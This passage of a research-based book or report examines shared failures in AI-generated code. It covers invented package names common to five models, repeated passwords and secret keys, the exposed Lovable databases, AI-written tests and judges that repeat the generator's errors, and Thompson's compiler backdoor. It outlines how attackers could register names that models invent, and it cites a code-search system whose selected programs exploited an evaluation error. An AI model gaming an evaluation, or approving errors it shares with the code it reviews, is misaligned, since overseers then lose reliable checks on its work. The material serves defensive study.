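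Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 pieces of code from 16 models released in 2023 and 2024. On average, commercial models invented 5.2 percent of the packages they mentioned, and open-source models invented 21.7 percent. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five newer models. About half of the 39,969 questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and an AI model had written the rest. The five models gave 199,840 answers in April 2026. In November, Churilov checked the suspicious package names against the live registries in two rounds, using two methods each time. A name counted as invented only if no such package existed when the model produced it.

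| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with at least one invented package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% |

For the best commercial model of 2024, 3.59 percent of package mentions named packages that did not exist. The leading models had therefore hardly improved since then, although DeepSeek's openly available model had caught up with the commercial ones. GPT-5.4-mini invented packages at the highest rate per mention but the lowest rate per answer, mainly because it refused or gave no usable code for 31.5 percent of the questions.

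These figures replace those in three earlier versions of the paper. In those versions, Churilov checked names against outdated lists and counted some correct code as wrong because the name a program uses for a package differed from its name in the registry. Correcting these errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. The new rates may be too low, because the method misses some kinds of download command and the models may have seen the questions in training. The rates are also for models working alone, and an agent that looks names up in the registry could avoid many of these mistakes.

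#### Names that all five models invent

Between them, the five models invented 2,282 different names. Churilov measured the overlap between two models by dividing the number of names that both invented by the number that at least one of them invented. The average was 0.22, so most of the names that one model invents do not come up with another. Yet all five models invented the same 104 names. For comparison, five lists of 700 names drawn at random from those 2,282 would have only about six names in common. (Haiku's actual list had 605.)

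The 104 shared names are also the ones that models invent most often. They make up less than 5 percent of the invented names but 42 percent of the mentions (2,699 of 6,363). On average, each shared name came up 26 times and each of the others fewer than twice. This resembles the Eckhardt–Lee model, in which a few hard inputs account for most joint failures. Switching to a second model would avoid most of the rare names but none of the shared ones.

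Models from the same company do not reliably share more mistakes than models from different companies. The two Claude models had an overlap of 0.18, close to the lowest of any pair, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini had the highest, at 0.34. Churilov suggests two reasons why unrelated models invent the same package names. Tutorials often refer to a package by an informal name, and models from every company learn from the same tutorials. Models also apply naming conventions to packages that don't follow them. More than half of the 104 names differ from a real package's name by a single character. If one company trained its model to avoid these names, the other companies' models would still produce them.

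An attacker could exploit this by asking several models ordinary programming questions, noting which invented names they have in common, and publishing a malicious package under one of those names. Churilov's full set of questions cost about $1,160 to run. Three developers, one using Claude, one Gemini and one DeepSeek, could then each receive code that requires that package and download the same malicious file, even though they have no project, supplier or AI model in common. Testing any one model would not have shown that the others invent the same name.

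Not all 104 names are open to attackers. Four belong to a group of names that npm reserves for one organisation, and PyPI blocks some others. The security firm Socket judged the remaining 12 npm names available. PyPI's staff said that 41 names on an earlier version of the list were available, but they have not yet assessed the corrected version.

Churilov published the shared names by mistake on 30 April 2026, and they stayed public until November, which gave some evidence on whether attackers act on such lists. In about six months, people registered 1 of the 104 shared names and 24 of the other 2,178 invented names, or about 1 percent of each group. In a stricter comparison of names with similar length and frequency, people registered none of 87 published names and 2 of 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no detectable effect, but the groups were small, and the archived copy of the list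 had only 20 downloads.

At least one of the 25 registrations carried malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that attackers had used to distribute malware before the registries removed it. The attackers may have chosen these names for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Passwords and keys that repeat

A program that depends on a nonexistent package fails the first time it runs. Repeated passwords and keys are harder to notice, because each one works.

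*Vibe Password Generation* describes a small test in which the security firm Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. Standard strength meters rated the first result excellent, with about 100 bits of entropy, so someone guessing at random would need about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts. But the 50 answers contained only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times. Two answers picked at random from the 50 would be identical about one time in eight. Strength meters cannot detect this repetition because they score each password separately, as if it had been generated at random.

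GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash seldom repeated a whole password, but their passwords followed strong patterns. Nearly all of GPT-5.2's began with the same letter. Irregular used the probabilities that GPT-5.2 assigned to each character to estimate that one of its 20-character passwords had about 20 bits of entropy instead of the expected 120, so an attacker would need about a million guesses. The estimate for Claude was 27 bits. Even that overstates the strength of Claude's most common password, which made up 36 percent of its passwords in this sample and which an attacker who knew of the pattern would try first.

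Raising the temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, hardly helped. At Claude's maximum temperature, the most common password still came up twice in ten attempts. Almeida and colleagues had similarly found that raising the temperature did little to reduce systematic errors in programs.

Coding agents often avoided the problem by running a standard command that produces random characters. Whether they did so depended on small differences in wording. With Opus 4.6, the agent Claude Code usually ran such a command when the researchers asked it to "generate" a password, but made one up when they asked it to "suggest" one. Developers may not know that they have asked for a password. Some agents wrote an invented password into the settings when the researchers told them to set up a database server. A search of GitHub for fragments typical of AI-made passwords returned dozens of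 files, including test code and setup instructions. Irregular did not count how many working systems rely on such passwords.

Invicti's *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025) reports a similar pattern in whole applications. The researcher asked models including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for production-ready web applications, varying the theme, programming language and model settings, and collected 20,656 applications. The same obvious phrase appeared as a secret in 1,182 of them (5.7 percent). Several models used that phrase, and each model also repeated other secrets of its own.

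Many web applications give each user who logs in a token, a short text that records who they are and whether they are an administrator. The application signs the token with a secret key to detect changes, so anyone who knows the key can forge a valid token. In a restaurant-ordering application written by GPT-5, the researcher logged in as a customer, changed the role in the token to administrator, signed it with the key GPT-5 uses most often, and gained control of the menu and the orders. Ordinary testing of the login page would not reveal the flaw, because logins work normally even when the key is predictable.

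The applications contained fewer of the classic vulnerabilities than the researcher expected. Automated scanners reported many, but the researcher checked a few dozen of the most serious reports by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms. Repeated secrets and default logins were more typical problems. This fits the interceptor experiment, in which newer models made few mistakes but often made the same ones.

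Invicti sells a security scanner, so it has a commercial interest in finding such flaws. The researcher did not edit or deploy the applications, and developers might have replaced some of the keys before launch. The company has since added the common keys to its scanner, which now tries them on every application it tests. An attacker can also compile a list of these keys and try them.

### One weakness in many apps from one service

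The clearest evidence from deployed software concerns Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a written description. The generator here means the model together with its surrounding tools, including the way Lovable's applications store their data. The user's browser sends requests directly to an online database, usually hosted by Supabase. Anyone can alter the requests their own browser sends, so the database needs rules that determine which rows each visitor may read or change. Without these rules, a visitor can retrieve a complete table of users.

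In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) reports finding an application with this weakness on 20 March 2025. He and a colleague then wrote a script that opened the home page of each project in Lovable's public showcase, recorded its requests to outside services and tried to change them into requests for all the data. By the next day they had examined 1,645 projects and found 303 inadequately protected connections in 170 of them (10.3 percent). The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to other paid services.

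The true share could be higher, because the script looked only at home pages and never logged in. But some of the connections may have led to data the owners meant to publish. Palmer and his colleague worked at Replit, which sells a competing service, but in April an engineer at Palantir independently found the same weakness and showed publicly that it exposed people's debts and home addresses.

Lovable added a security scan that month, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a database had any access rule, not whether the rule was right, so a rule that let everyone in would pass. In May he retested the first application, which a Lovable employee maintained. The database now appeared to enforce its rules for logged-in users, but when Palmer removed the part of the request that identified him, it let him read everything and add a record marked as paid.

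INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in a catalogue of known vulnerabilities, gives the weakness a severity of 9.3 out of 10. It also records Lovable's objection that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Palmer thought many users did not understand the database's access rules, so the cause was probably both what Lovable generated and what its customers failed to set up. This affects who should pay for the damage, but the applications share a flaw either way. Safe default settings would have protected customers who did not know about access rules.

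About nine in ten projects showed no weakness on their home pages, so the shared generator did not give them all the same flaw. But a single script exposed the other 170 in about a day. GCVE (2025), another vulnerability catalogue, includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that attackers can automate the attack. The projects had different owners and purposes, and would probably never have failed together in ordinary use.

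### Vulnerabilities in code that people kept

The repeated keys came from applications generated for a test, and Lovable's customers may not represent software developers in general. Research on bugs in AI-written code has mostly not addressed how often such code in established projects contains vulnerabilities, or whether the same ones recur. In *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code*, Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies in a search that they later extended to June 2026. The most commonly reported bugs made programs do the wrong thing or stop working, and different models tended to produce different patterns of bugs.

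Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, classified 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written for contest problems. More than 52,000 of them would not compile, so anyone who tried to run them would notice the fault. The models also often left out basic checks on a program's input or its use of memory, a finding more relevant to common-mode flaws. A program without such checks can pass every ordinary test and still fail on a number that is too large. Even GPT-4.1-mini, one of the stronger models, made this mistake. However, contest problems usually state what inputs a program will receive, so human contestants often leave out these checks too.

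*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined code changes accepted into the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects from 2022 to mid-2025, along with more than 7,000 code changes linked to published vulnerabilities. Developers seldom record which code AI wrote, so the researchers built a detector to estimate it.

The detector classified 50.7 percent of the code with errors in preparing output for another program as AI-written, and 43.1 percent of the code with weak cryptography, the highest shares for any types of vulnerability. Overall, people had introduced more than three quarters of the vulnerabilities. Those attributed to AI were about as severe as those attributed to people, but attackers could reach a larger share of them over a network (86.8 percent, compared with 80.8 percent).

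The detector is too inaccurate to support much of this. On a benchmark with equal amounts of human and AI code, it was right 72 percent of the time and misclassified about 29 percent of the human code as AI-written. If the same error rate applied, a project with no AI code would appear to be about 29 percent AI-written. False alarms alone could therefore explain the shares Wang and colleagues report for Java files (25 percent) and C files (27 percent), but not the 45 percent they report for TypeScript. The benchmark's human code also dates from 2008 to 2010, so the detector may partly respond to the code's age.

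The paper also contradicts itself on whether AI introduces more vulnerabilities than it repairs. Its most relevant claim is that nearly identical insecure passages recur in unrelated projects, which would be direct evidence of common-mode flaws in established software. But the paper does not report how many such passages there were or how many projects contained them.

### What AI makes alike, and what it does not

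Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that AI makes the wording of code more alike, but found no clear sign that it makes programmers' methods more alike. The study covers 61,565 public Python programs that 28,926 people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where the competitors in each contest work on the same data-analysis problem.

One arbitrary choice, the random seed, did become much more uniform. Programs that use random numbers often set a seed, a starting value that makes the results repeatable. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Around the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42 percent of the submissions that set a seed used 42. By May 2026, 92 percent did. The share was already rising before ChatGPT, but it rose much faster afterwards.

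To study code more broadly, Burtch compared submissions to the same contest using two measures. The first counts words and symbols to capture how the code is written. The second captures the approach, using an AI model trained to find code that does similar things. On artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, the first measure grouped programs by naming style and the second by method. For each measure, Burtch calculated the average distance between submissions and the number of independent directions in which they varied. The table shows how the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release.

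| Measure | Change in monthly trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between submissions, wording | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Distance between submissions, approach | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to +0.0006 |
| Directions of variation, wording | −0.160 | −0.239 to −0.081 |
| Directions of variation, approach | +0.044 | −0.019 to +0.106 |

Wording became more alike by both measures. The distance result for approach is inconclusive because its interval includes a decline as large as the one in wording. The number of directions is better evidence that approaches stayed diverse. The pattern was similar among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners does not explain it.

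A more direct comparison used comments in the code to estimate the share of each contest's work that involved AI. Where that share was ten percentage points higher, the average distance in wording was 0.017 lower and the average distance in approach was 0.009 lower. AI use may therefore go with slightly more similar approaches as well as more similar wording, though the difference in approach was about half as large.

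The convergence was greatest in variable names and in routine steps such as loading data and drawing charts, but competitors' choice of machine-learning algorithm did not converge. Burtch suggests that people tell the model which algorithm to use and leave the routine details to it. If so, the variety of algorithms does little to prevent common-mode flaws, because many of them lie in the routine details. Someone who asks for a payroll program is unlikely to specify how it should measure elapsed time, and someone who asks for a web application may not mention its secret key.

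Contests also reward people for finding a different approach, while most business software projects do not. Burtch expects more convergence where people have no reason to be original. During a Kaggle contest, competitors see their scores on one part of the data, and the final ranking uses another part. In contests with more similar submissions, scores dropped more from the first part to the second. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if similar programs shared weaknesses that the first part did not reveal.

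### From a recurring flaw to a simultaneous failure

A choice can recur in nearly every program without causing failures, as the random seed 42 usually does. A recurring flaw causes simultaneous failures only if something triggers it in many artifacts at once. For the flaws in these surveys, the trigger would usually be an attacker.

The table applies the measured rates to a company with 100 programs from one generator. It assumes that each program has the flaw with the same probability, independently of the others, and that an attacker tries to exploit all 100.

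| Flaw | Rate in the survey | Average number affected out of 100 | Chance that ten or more are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's most common password | 36% of requests | 36 | almost certain |
| Exposed database in a Lovable project | 10.3% of projects | 10 | 59% |
| Most common secret in web applications | 5.7% of applications | 6 | 6% |
| One package name that all five models invent | about 0.013% of answers | 0.01 | practically zero |

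These numbers are only illustrative. The rate for web applications is an average over many models, and one model may use the phrase far more often than another. A company that relies on a single generator could therefore have many more affected programs than the table suggests, or none. Attackers also cannot reach every program, and a password for a database inside a private network is harder to exploit than one for a database on the open internet.

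An invented package name poses a different kind of risk from the other flaws. It is unlikely to affect two programs at the same company, but ten million answers like those in the survey would contain a given shared name about 1,300 times. The victims would be spread across unrelated organisations and would not all fail at once, since each developer gets the malicious package only when they download it.

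The surveys of package names, passwords, secret keys and Lovable projects cannot show that AI-written software has more of these flaws than human-written software, because none of them includes a matching sample of human work. People also choose weak passwords, leave default keys in place and misconfigure databases, and Invicti thinks models learned the common keys from code that people wrote.

A useful survey of common-mode risk would give people and AI models the same varied set of jobs and count how often two unrelated programs share the same flaw. Comparing total flaws would not be enough. Suppose people and an AI model each give 6 percent of applications a weak key. If the people choose a thousand different keys and the model always chooses the same one, an attacker needs a thousand guesses to break into all of those human-written applications, but only one for the AI-written ones.

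## When tests and reviewers share the generator's errors

The calculations about separate trials assume that the tester can tell a wrong output from a right one. The tester does this with a test oracle, which may be a reference program, a list of expected answers or a person who reads the output. If the oracle shares a mistake with the program, further testing won't reveal it.

Suppose the company adds a test for the night the clocks go back, and the AI model that wrote the payroll program also writes the test. To find the expected pay for a shift from 22:00 to 06:00, the model subtracts the start time from the end time and gets eight hours, but the shift lasts nine. The faulty program therefore passes the test that should have exposed it, while a correct program would fail.

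A reviewer can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose a reviewer, human or AI, catches 90 percent of ordinary errors but only 20 percent of those it shares with the generator. Suppose also that 50 out of 1,000 errors are shared before review.

| Review | Ordinary errors left | Shared errors left | Shared errors as a proportion of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| This reviewer, once | 95 | 40 | 30% |
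| This reviewer, twice | 9.5 | 32 | 77% |
| A weaker reviewer that catches 80% of both kinds | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| One review by each | 19 | 8 | 30% |

A single review removes 86.5 percent of the errors, but shared errors rise from 5 percent of the original total to 30 percent of what remains. A second pass by the same reviewer mostly removes more ordinary errors, even if we generously assume that it catches the same proportions again. The weaker reviewer leaves more errors in total (200 instead of 135) but only a quarter as many shared ones, so a company that mainly fears simultaneous failures might prefer it.

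### Tests written from faulty code

Tools that use AI models to write tests usually give the model the code it will test, so mistakes in the code can end up in the tests' expected answers. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often this happens. They took 318 pieces of Java code with real bugs from open-source projects, each with a faulty and a corrected version, and had eleven models write tests for them. A test asserts the bug if it passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one, and exposes the bug if it does the opposite. One faulty piece of code reports that two identical texts differ if the program stores them in different kinds of object. A model given this code wrote a test that requires it to report a difference.

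| What the model saw | Tests that assert the bug | Tests that expose the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected code | 0.46% | 8.51% |
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for errors first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Faulty code and a description of what it should do | 3.80% | 3.17% |
| The description alone | 2.69% | 4.50% |
| A description written after looking for errors | 1.91% | 4.98% |

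Most tests neither expected buggy behavior nor exposed a bug, since faulty code behaves correctly on most inputs. But when models saw the faulty code instead of the corrected code, they wrote eight times as many tests that expected the buggy behavior and about a third as many that exposed the bug. Telling them to look for errors made no difference while they could still see the code. Replacing the code with a description helped, even though a model had derived the description from the same faulty code.

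However, the description can reproduce the bug. The bug remained in 15 percent of the descriptions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 21 percent of those by Qwen3-Coder-Plus, even after both models had looked for errors. Half of the Gemini descriptions that kept the bug led to at least one test that asserted the buggy behavior, compared with 7 percent of those that did not.

People wrote these bugs, so a model can copy a mistake into a test without having made the mistake itself. Having another company's model write the tests may therefore help little if that model also sees the code. Using a stronger model may not help either. Models that wrote useful tests at higher rates when shown corrected code also tended to write bug-asserting tests at higher rates when shown faulty code (a correlation of 0.72).

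For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) had five AI models write 233,300 Python programs, half of them from deliberately defective instructions. Of these programs, 73,785 gave different results from a reference solution. The researchers excluded every fault that at least a quarter of the available tests would trigger, then kept each model's hardest fault on each task, which left 6,066 faults. They also assembled sets of AI-written tests that each met one of three common standards of thoroughness, such as running every line of the program.

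The test sets included an input that triggered the fault 32 to 39 percent of the time, but reported the fault only 1 to 2 percent of the time. So even when the tests made the program give a wrong output, they missed the fault about 19 times out of 20. With a reference program as the oracle, the same inputs would have caught every fault they triggered.

These rates apply only to the hard faults, as 59 percent of the faulty programs had faults that were easier to trigger. Some of the programs counted as faulty may be reasonable readings of bad instructions. Hamidi and colleagues group their results by the model that wrote the code, not the one that wrote the tests, so the figures do not show whether a different test writer would have done better.

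Here too, detection rose when a model wrote the expected answers from the task description alone, without seeing the code. The gain was about 6.6 percentage points on average, and in the best case detection rose from 1 to 28.6 percent. The gain appeared under only one of the three standards, which is odd because better expected answers should improve any set of tests.

Some tools let a model revise its tests over several rounds, which can make the problem worse. Zhao and colleagues gave models three rounds to repair tests that had failed to run. Models that saw the faulty code gained an average of 32 tests that treated a bug as correct behavior and 18 that exposed one. Models that saw the description instead gained 18 that treated a bug as correct and 36 that exposed one.

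AI-written tests can be effective at catching bugs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they caught 69 percent of 29 real Python bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17 percent. The comparison favours the AI tests because the model received extra context for each bug and the human tests were general-purpose. Still, it suggests that AI-written tests are weak mainly when a model infers the expected answers from wrong code.

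### Selection by a flawed test

A wrong test does more damage when developers use it to choose between programs. Suppose half of a generator's payroll programs mishandle the clock change. A correct test, which expects nine hours' pay, would reject the faulty half, but a test that expects eight hours rejects the correct half, so every accepted program has the flaw. An agent that revises its program until all the tests pass will also end up with the flaw, even if its first version was correct.

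Searching for the best score can also turn a rare flaw into a common one. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses AI models to write programs for graphics chips and searches for the fastest ones. Some of its speed-ups were false because they came from an error in the evaluation.

Suppose that one candidate program in 500 exploits such an error, which gives it the best score. A search through 1,000 candidates then has an 86 percent chance of finding and selecting such a program. If a company ran a separate search for each of its 100 programs, about 86 of the selected programs would exploit the same error, although only 0.2 percent of the candidates did.

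### How often models give the same wrong answer

An AI reviewer would be a better check if its errors were independent of the generator's. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested whether language models' errors are independent, using three datasets, in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

| Data | Models | Measure | Result | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard, 12,032 questions | 349 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 42% | 13% |
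| Helm leaderboard, 14,042 questions | 71 | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job | 20 | Correlation between errors in two models' ratings | about 0.65 | 0 |

The chance level is higher on Helm because its questions have three wrong options, while most Hugging Face questions have nine. The résumé figure is for two models of average accuracy from different companies. Errors are measured against a human rating, so a mistake by the rater would shift every model's apparent error in the same direction and raise the correlation.

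On Hugging Face, two models agreed on wrong answers 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same developer, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same base architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than two average models. One pair on Helm, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no connection between them.

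A faulty answer key can explain some of the errors that models appear to share. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models' answers on a multiple-choice test with more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same "wrong" option, but on six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such questions were rare, though, and every pair of models chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

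Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked directly at AI models that judge other models' work. They first measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 percent of questions correctly, and every question has four options. If they were independent, both would be right on 64 percent of questions and would give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent, so they would agree 65.3 percent of the time. If they actually agree 75 percent of the time, κ is 0.28. (The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to every option.)

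Nine models judged other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. After adjusting for the accuracy of the judged models, similarity and score still correlated, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, scored a small Qwen model as 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model as 67 percent correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

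Kim and colleagues explain how such a bias can arise without any preference for a particular company. They used each judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge then marks a wrong answer as right whenever it gave the same wrong answer, which inflates the scores of weaker models. It also marks down stronger models for correct answers to questions the judge got wrong.

Goel and colleagues note that their correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Judging answers to exam questions also differs from reviewing code, where a reviewer can run the program. But a company that relies on an AI reviewer should expect it to accept some of the generator's mistakes as correct.

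Adding more reviewers may not solve the problem of shared errors if the reviewers see each other's comments. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of "conformity bias", in which AI agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating independently. A unanimous verdict would then be weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests.

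### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. This agrees with the leaderboard results but seems to contradict Nogueira and colleagues' experiment on 224 contest problems, in which stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

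The tasks and measures differ enough for both results to be right. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. A weak model may choose any of them, while a stronger one can rule out the obviously wrong options and choose the most plausible wrong one, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. A program can go wrong in far more ways. The contest experiment measured whether two faulty programs failed the same tests, even if their outputs differed, whereas the leaderboard study counted only identical wrong answers. Nogueira and colleagues had also already removed the easiest and hardest problems and any program that failed a basic test, which changes the failures left to compare.

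A higher correlation between models' errors does not necessarily mean more joint failures. Suppose two weak models are each wrong on half of all questions. Both are wrong on a quarter of the questions, the rate expected by chance, and they give the same wrong answer to 40 percent of those. Now suppose two strong models are each wrong on 10 percent of questions. Both are wrong on 3 percent, three times the rate expected by chance, and they give the same wrong answer to 80 percent of those.

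| | Same wrong answer, share of all questions | Share of one model's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Two weak models | 10% | 20% |
| Two strong models | 2.4% | 24% |

The strong models' errors are more closely correlated, but they give the same wrong answer less than a quarter as often as the weak models do. A company that switched its generator and reviewer from the weak pair to the strong pair would have far fewer shared errors, but the reviewer would repeat a slightly larger share of the errors the generator still made.

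The code experiments also have mixed results. The interceptor experiment used more recent models, and faulty programs from several companies' agents failed on the same 419 inputs. There is little reason to assume that better models will make independent mistakes.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

Back-to-back testing needs no oracle, so a company could use it to compare several programs that one generator wrote for the same job. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) derive a lower bound on the programs' error rate from how often they disagree. If a task has one right answer for each input, two programs can give different outputs only if at least one of them is wrong. If each is wrong with probability *e*, the probability *d* that they differ is therefore at most 2*e*. For example, two programs that disagree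 on 10 percent of inputs must have an average error rate of at least 5 percent.

The researchers had 16 models write ten programs for each task in two standard sets of small Python problems, and ran the programs on 1,000 inputs per task. Disagreement among the ten programs revealed 69 percent of the tasks on which a model made any errors in one set and 66 percent in the other. When all ten programs agreed, the average error rate fell from 30 to 19 percent in one set and from 11 to 5 percent in the other. Some of the remaining errors may be due to mistakes in the reference solutions.

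This check is weakest against the flaws that one generator repeats most consistently. If a fraction θ of its programs give the same wrong output on an input and the rest are correct, two programs disagree on that input with probability

2θ(1 − θ)

The chance that two programs disagree is highest, at 50 percent, when half the programs make the mistake, and falls to zero when all of them do. If 95 percent of the programs make the mistake, there is a 60 percent chance that ten programs all make it, in which case comparing them gives no warning. At 99 percent, the chance is 90 percent. Bradley asked GPT-4o nine questions 1,200 times each, without the background passages that came with them. On three of the questions, it chose the same wrong answer more than 99 percent of the time. Repeating those three questions a few times would have made the answers look reliable.

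Generating more programs and using a higher temperature both help detect less consistent errors. With GPT-4o, going from ten programs to fifty raised the detection rate from 72 to 81 percent in one set and from 70 to 82 percent in the other. Increasing the temperature from 0.2 to 1 raised the rate from 54 to 81 percent in the first set and from 56 to 76 percent in the second. For small programs, ten attempts cost about two cents per task. If a specification can be read two ways, a disagreement between programs may not reveal an error, but it still shows that the requirement needs clarifying.

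### What other checks still share

Using a reviewer from another model family removes some shared errors, but the developer's name doesn't reliably indicate how many. On Hugging Face, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures gave the same wrong answer about 40 percent of the time, three times the chance level. By contrast, Bradley found that the errors of Llama 3 70B Instruct differed sharply from those of every other model in the study, including close relatives. It makes more sense to measure the overlap in errors between a particular generator and reviewer.

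To measure how many of a generator's errors a reviewer would miss, a company needs to test the reviewer on errors like the generator's. Testers often judge a set of tests by planting small artificial mistakes in a program and counting how many the tests catch. Earlier research found that such mistakes are a fair stand-in for human ones, but Hamidi and colleagues found that they do not represent AI models' mistakes well. A reviewer might therefore catch 90 percent of the planted errors and still miss most of the errors it shares with the generator. A better trial would use real errors from that generator that the company found by other means and the reviewer has not seen.

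People who write tests without looking at the code avoid copying its mistakes, and Hamidi and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the expected answers. This work is slow when a generator produces thousands of programs. People also share blind spots with AI models, partly because the models learned from human code. The students in 1986 and the agents in 2026 both misjudged the same geometry, though their mistakes often differed.

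A reference program gives an expected answer for every input, so testers can check a million cases as easily as ten. But most new programs have no reference, because a program that already gave the right answers could usually be used instead. The company could compare its payroll program with the one it replaces, provided that the old program handled the clock change correctly. If an AI model writes the reference, the comparison only detects disagreement and misses any error that both programs make.

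Formal proof removes the need to choose test inputs because it covers every input at once. It establishes that a program satisfies a precise mathematical statement of what it should do, but someone still has to write that statement. If the statement defines hours worked as the clock time at the end of a shift minus the clock time at the start, the payroll program satisfies it and still underpays the night staff.

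All these checks can depend on the same specification. Ron and colleagues cite earlier work in which Bishop identified ambiguities and omissions in specifications as important sources of common-mode faults. If the company's only instruction is "pay for the time between clocking in and clocking out", a second model, a human tester and someone writing a formal proof may all miss the clock change. Catching that omission requires information from outside the specification, such as the correct pay for a past October night or a complaint from someone who worked nine hours.

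## Hidden defects that a tool passes to everything it makes

Nobody chose the clock change as a trigger, and a tester who knew payroll well might have thought of it. Someone who plants a defect can choose a trigger that no tester would think of, such as a secret password. No number of trials without that trigger can reveal the defect. If the defect is in the tool that makes the programs, it can spread to all of them.

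### Thompson's compiler

A compiler translates source code, which people can read and write, into an executable, the file of instructions that a computer runs. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) described how a compiler can add a backdoor (a secret means of access) to a program whose source code looks clean.

Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so an existing compiler translates the source of each new version. Thompson first showed a harmless consequence. Suppose programmers want a compiler to accept \v as the vertical tab character. They first put the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. They can then replace the 11 with \v, because the installed compiler already translates \v as 11. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later version still contains it.

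An attack can persist in the same way. Thompson made the compiler recognise the source of the Unix login program and add code that accepts a password of his choosing as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this, so he added a second piece of code that recognises the compiler's source and inserts both pieces. After compiling this version once, he could delete both pieces from the source. The compiler would put them back whenever it compiled its own clean source, and the login program would keep its secret password "with no trace in source anywhere".

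Every login program that this compiler produced would pass if tested on its own. If the secret password were eight random letters and digits, a million random guesses would have about one chance in 200 million of including it. Recompiling everything from clean source would not help, because the corrupted compiler would do the recompiling.

Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, and accounts differ on what happened. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that nobody ever detected it. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of personal notes that cites online discussions, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. If so, a mistake in the attack exposed it, rather than tests of the login program. Attackers have since used compilers to spread viruses, including one for the programming tool Delphi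 in 2009, according to the blog post *Ken Thompson* (jpluimers, 2016).

### Checking one compiler with another

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for this attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. The test uses a second compiler, T, to check a suspect compiler, A. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be the program that A produces when it compiles its own source.

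| Step | Result if A is honest | Result if A is corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| A compiles A's source | A file identical to A | A file identical to A |
| T compiles A's source, producing compiler B | B behaves as the source specifies | B behaves as the source specifies |
| B compiles A's source | A file identical to A | A file that differs from A |

The first step is only a control, because a corrupted compiler passes it by inserting the attack again. An uncorrupted compiler may fail it if its developers did not record all the settings they used.

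B will differ from A because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. But if A is not corrupted, both behave as A's source specifies and produce the same output from the same input, so the file that B makes from A's source should match A exactly. If A is corrupted, it contains extra code that T never put into B, and the file will not match A.

Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers. One was a small compiler that contained a deliberate attack, and another was GCC, a large compiler in wide industrial use. The main assumptions are these:

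- T gives the same meaning as A's source requires to every part of the language that the source uses.
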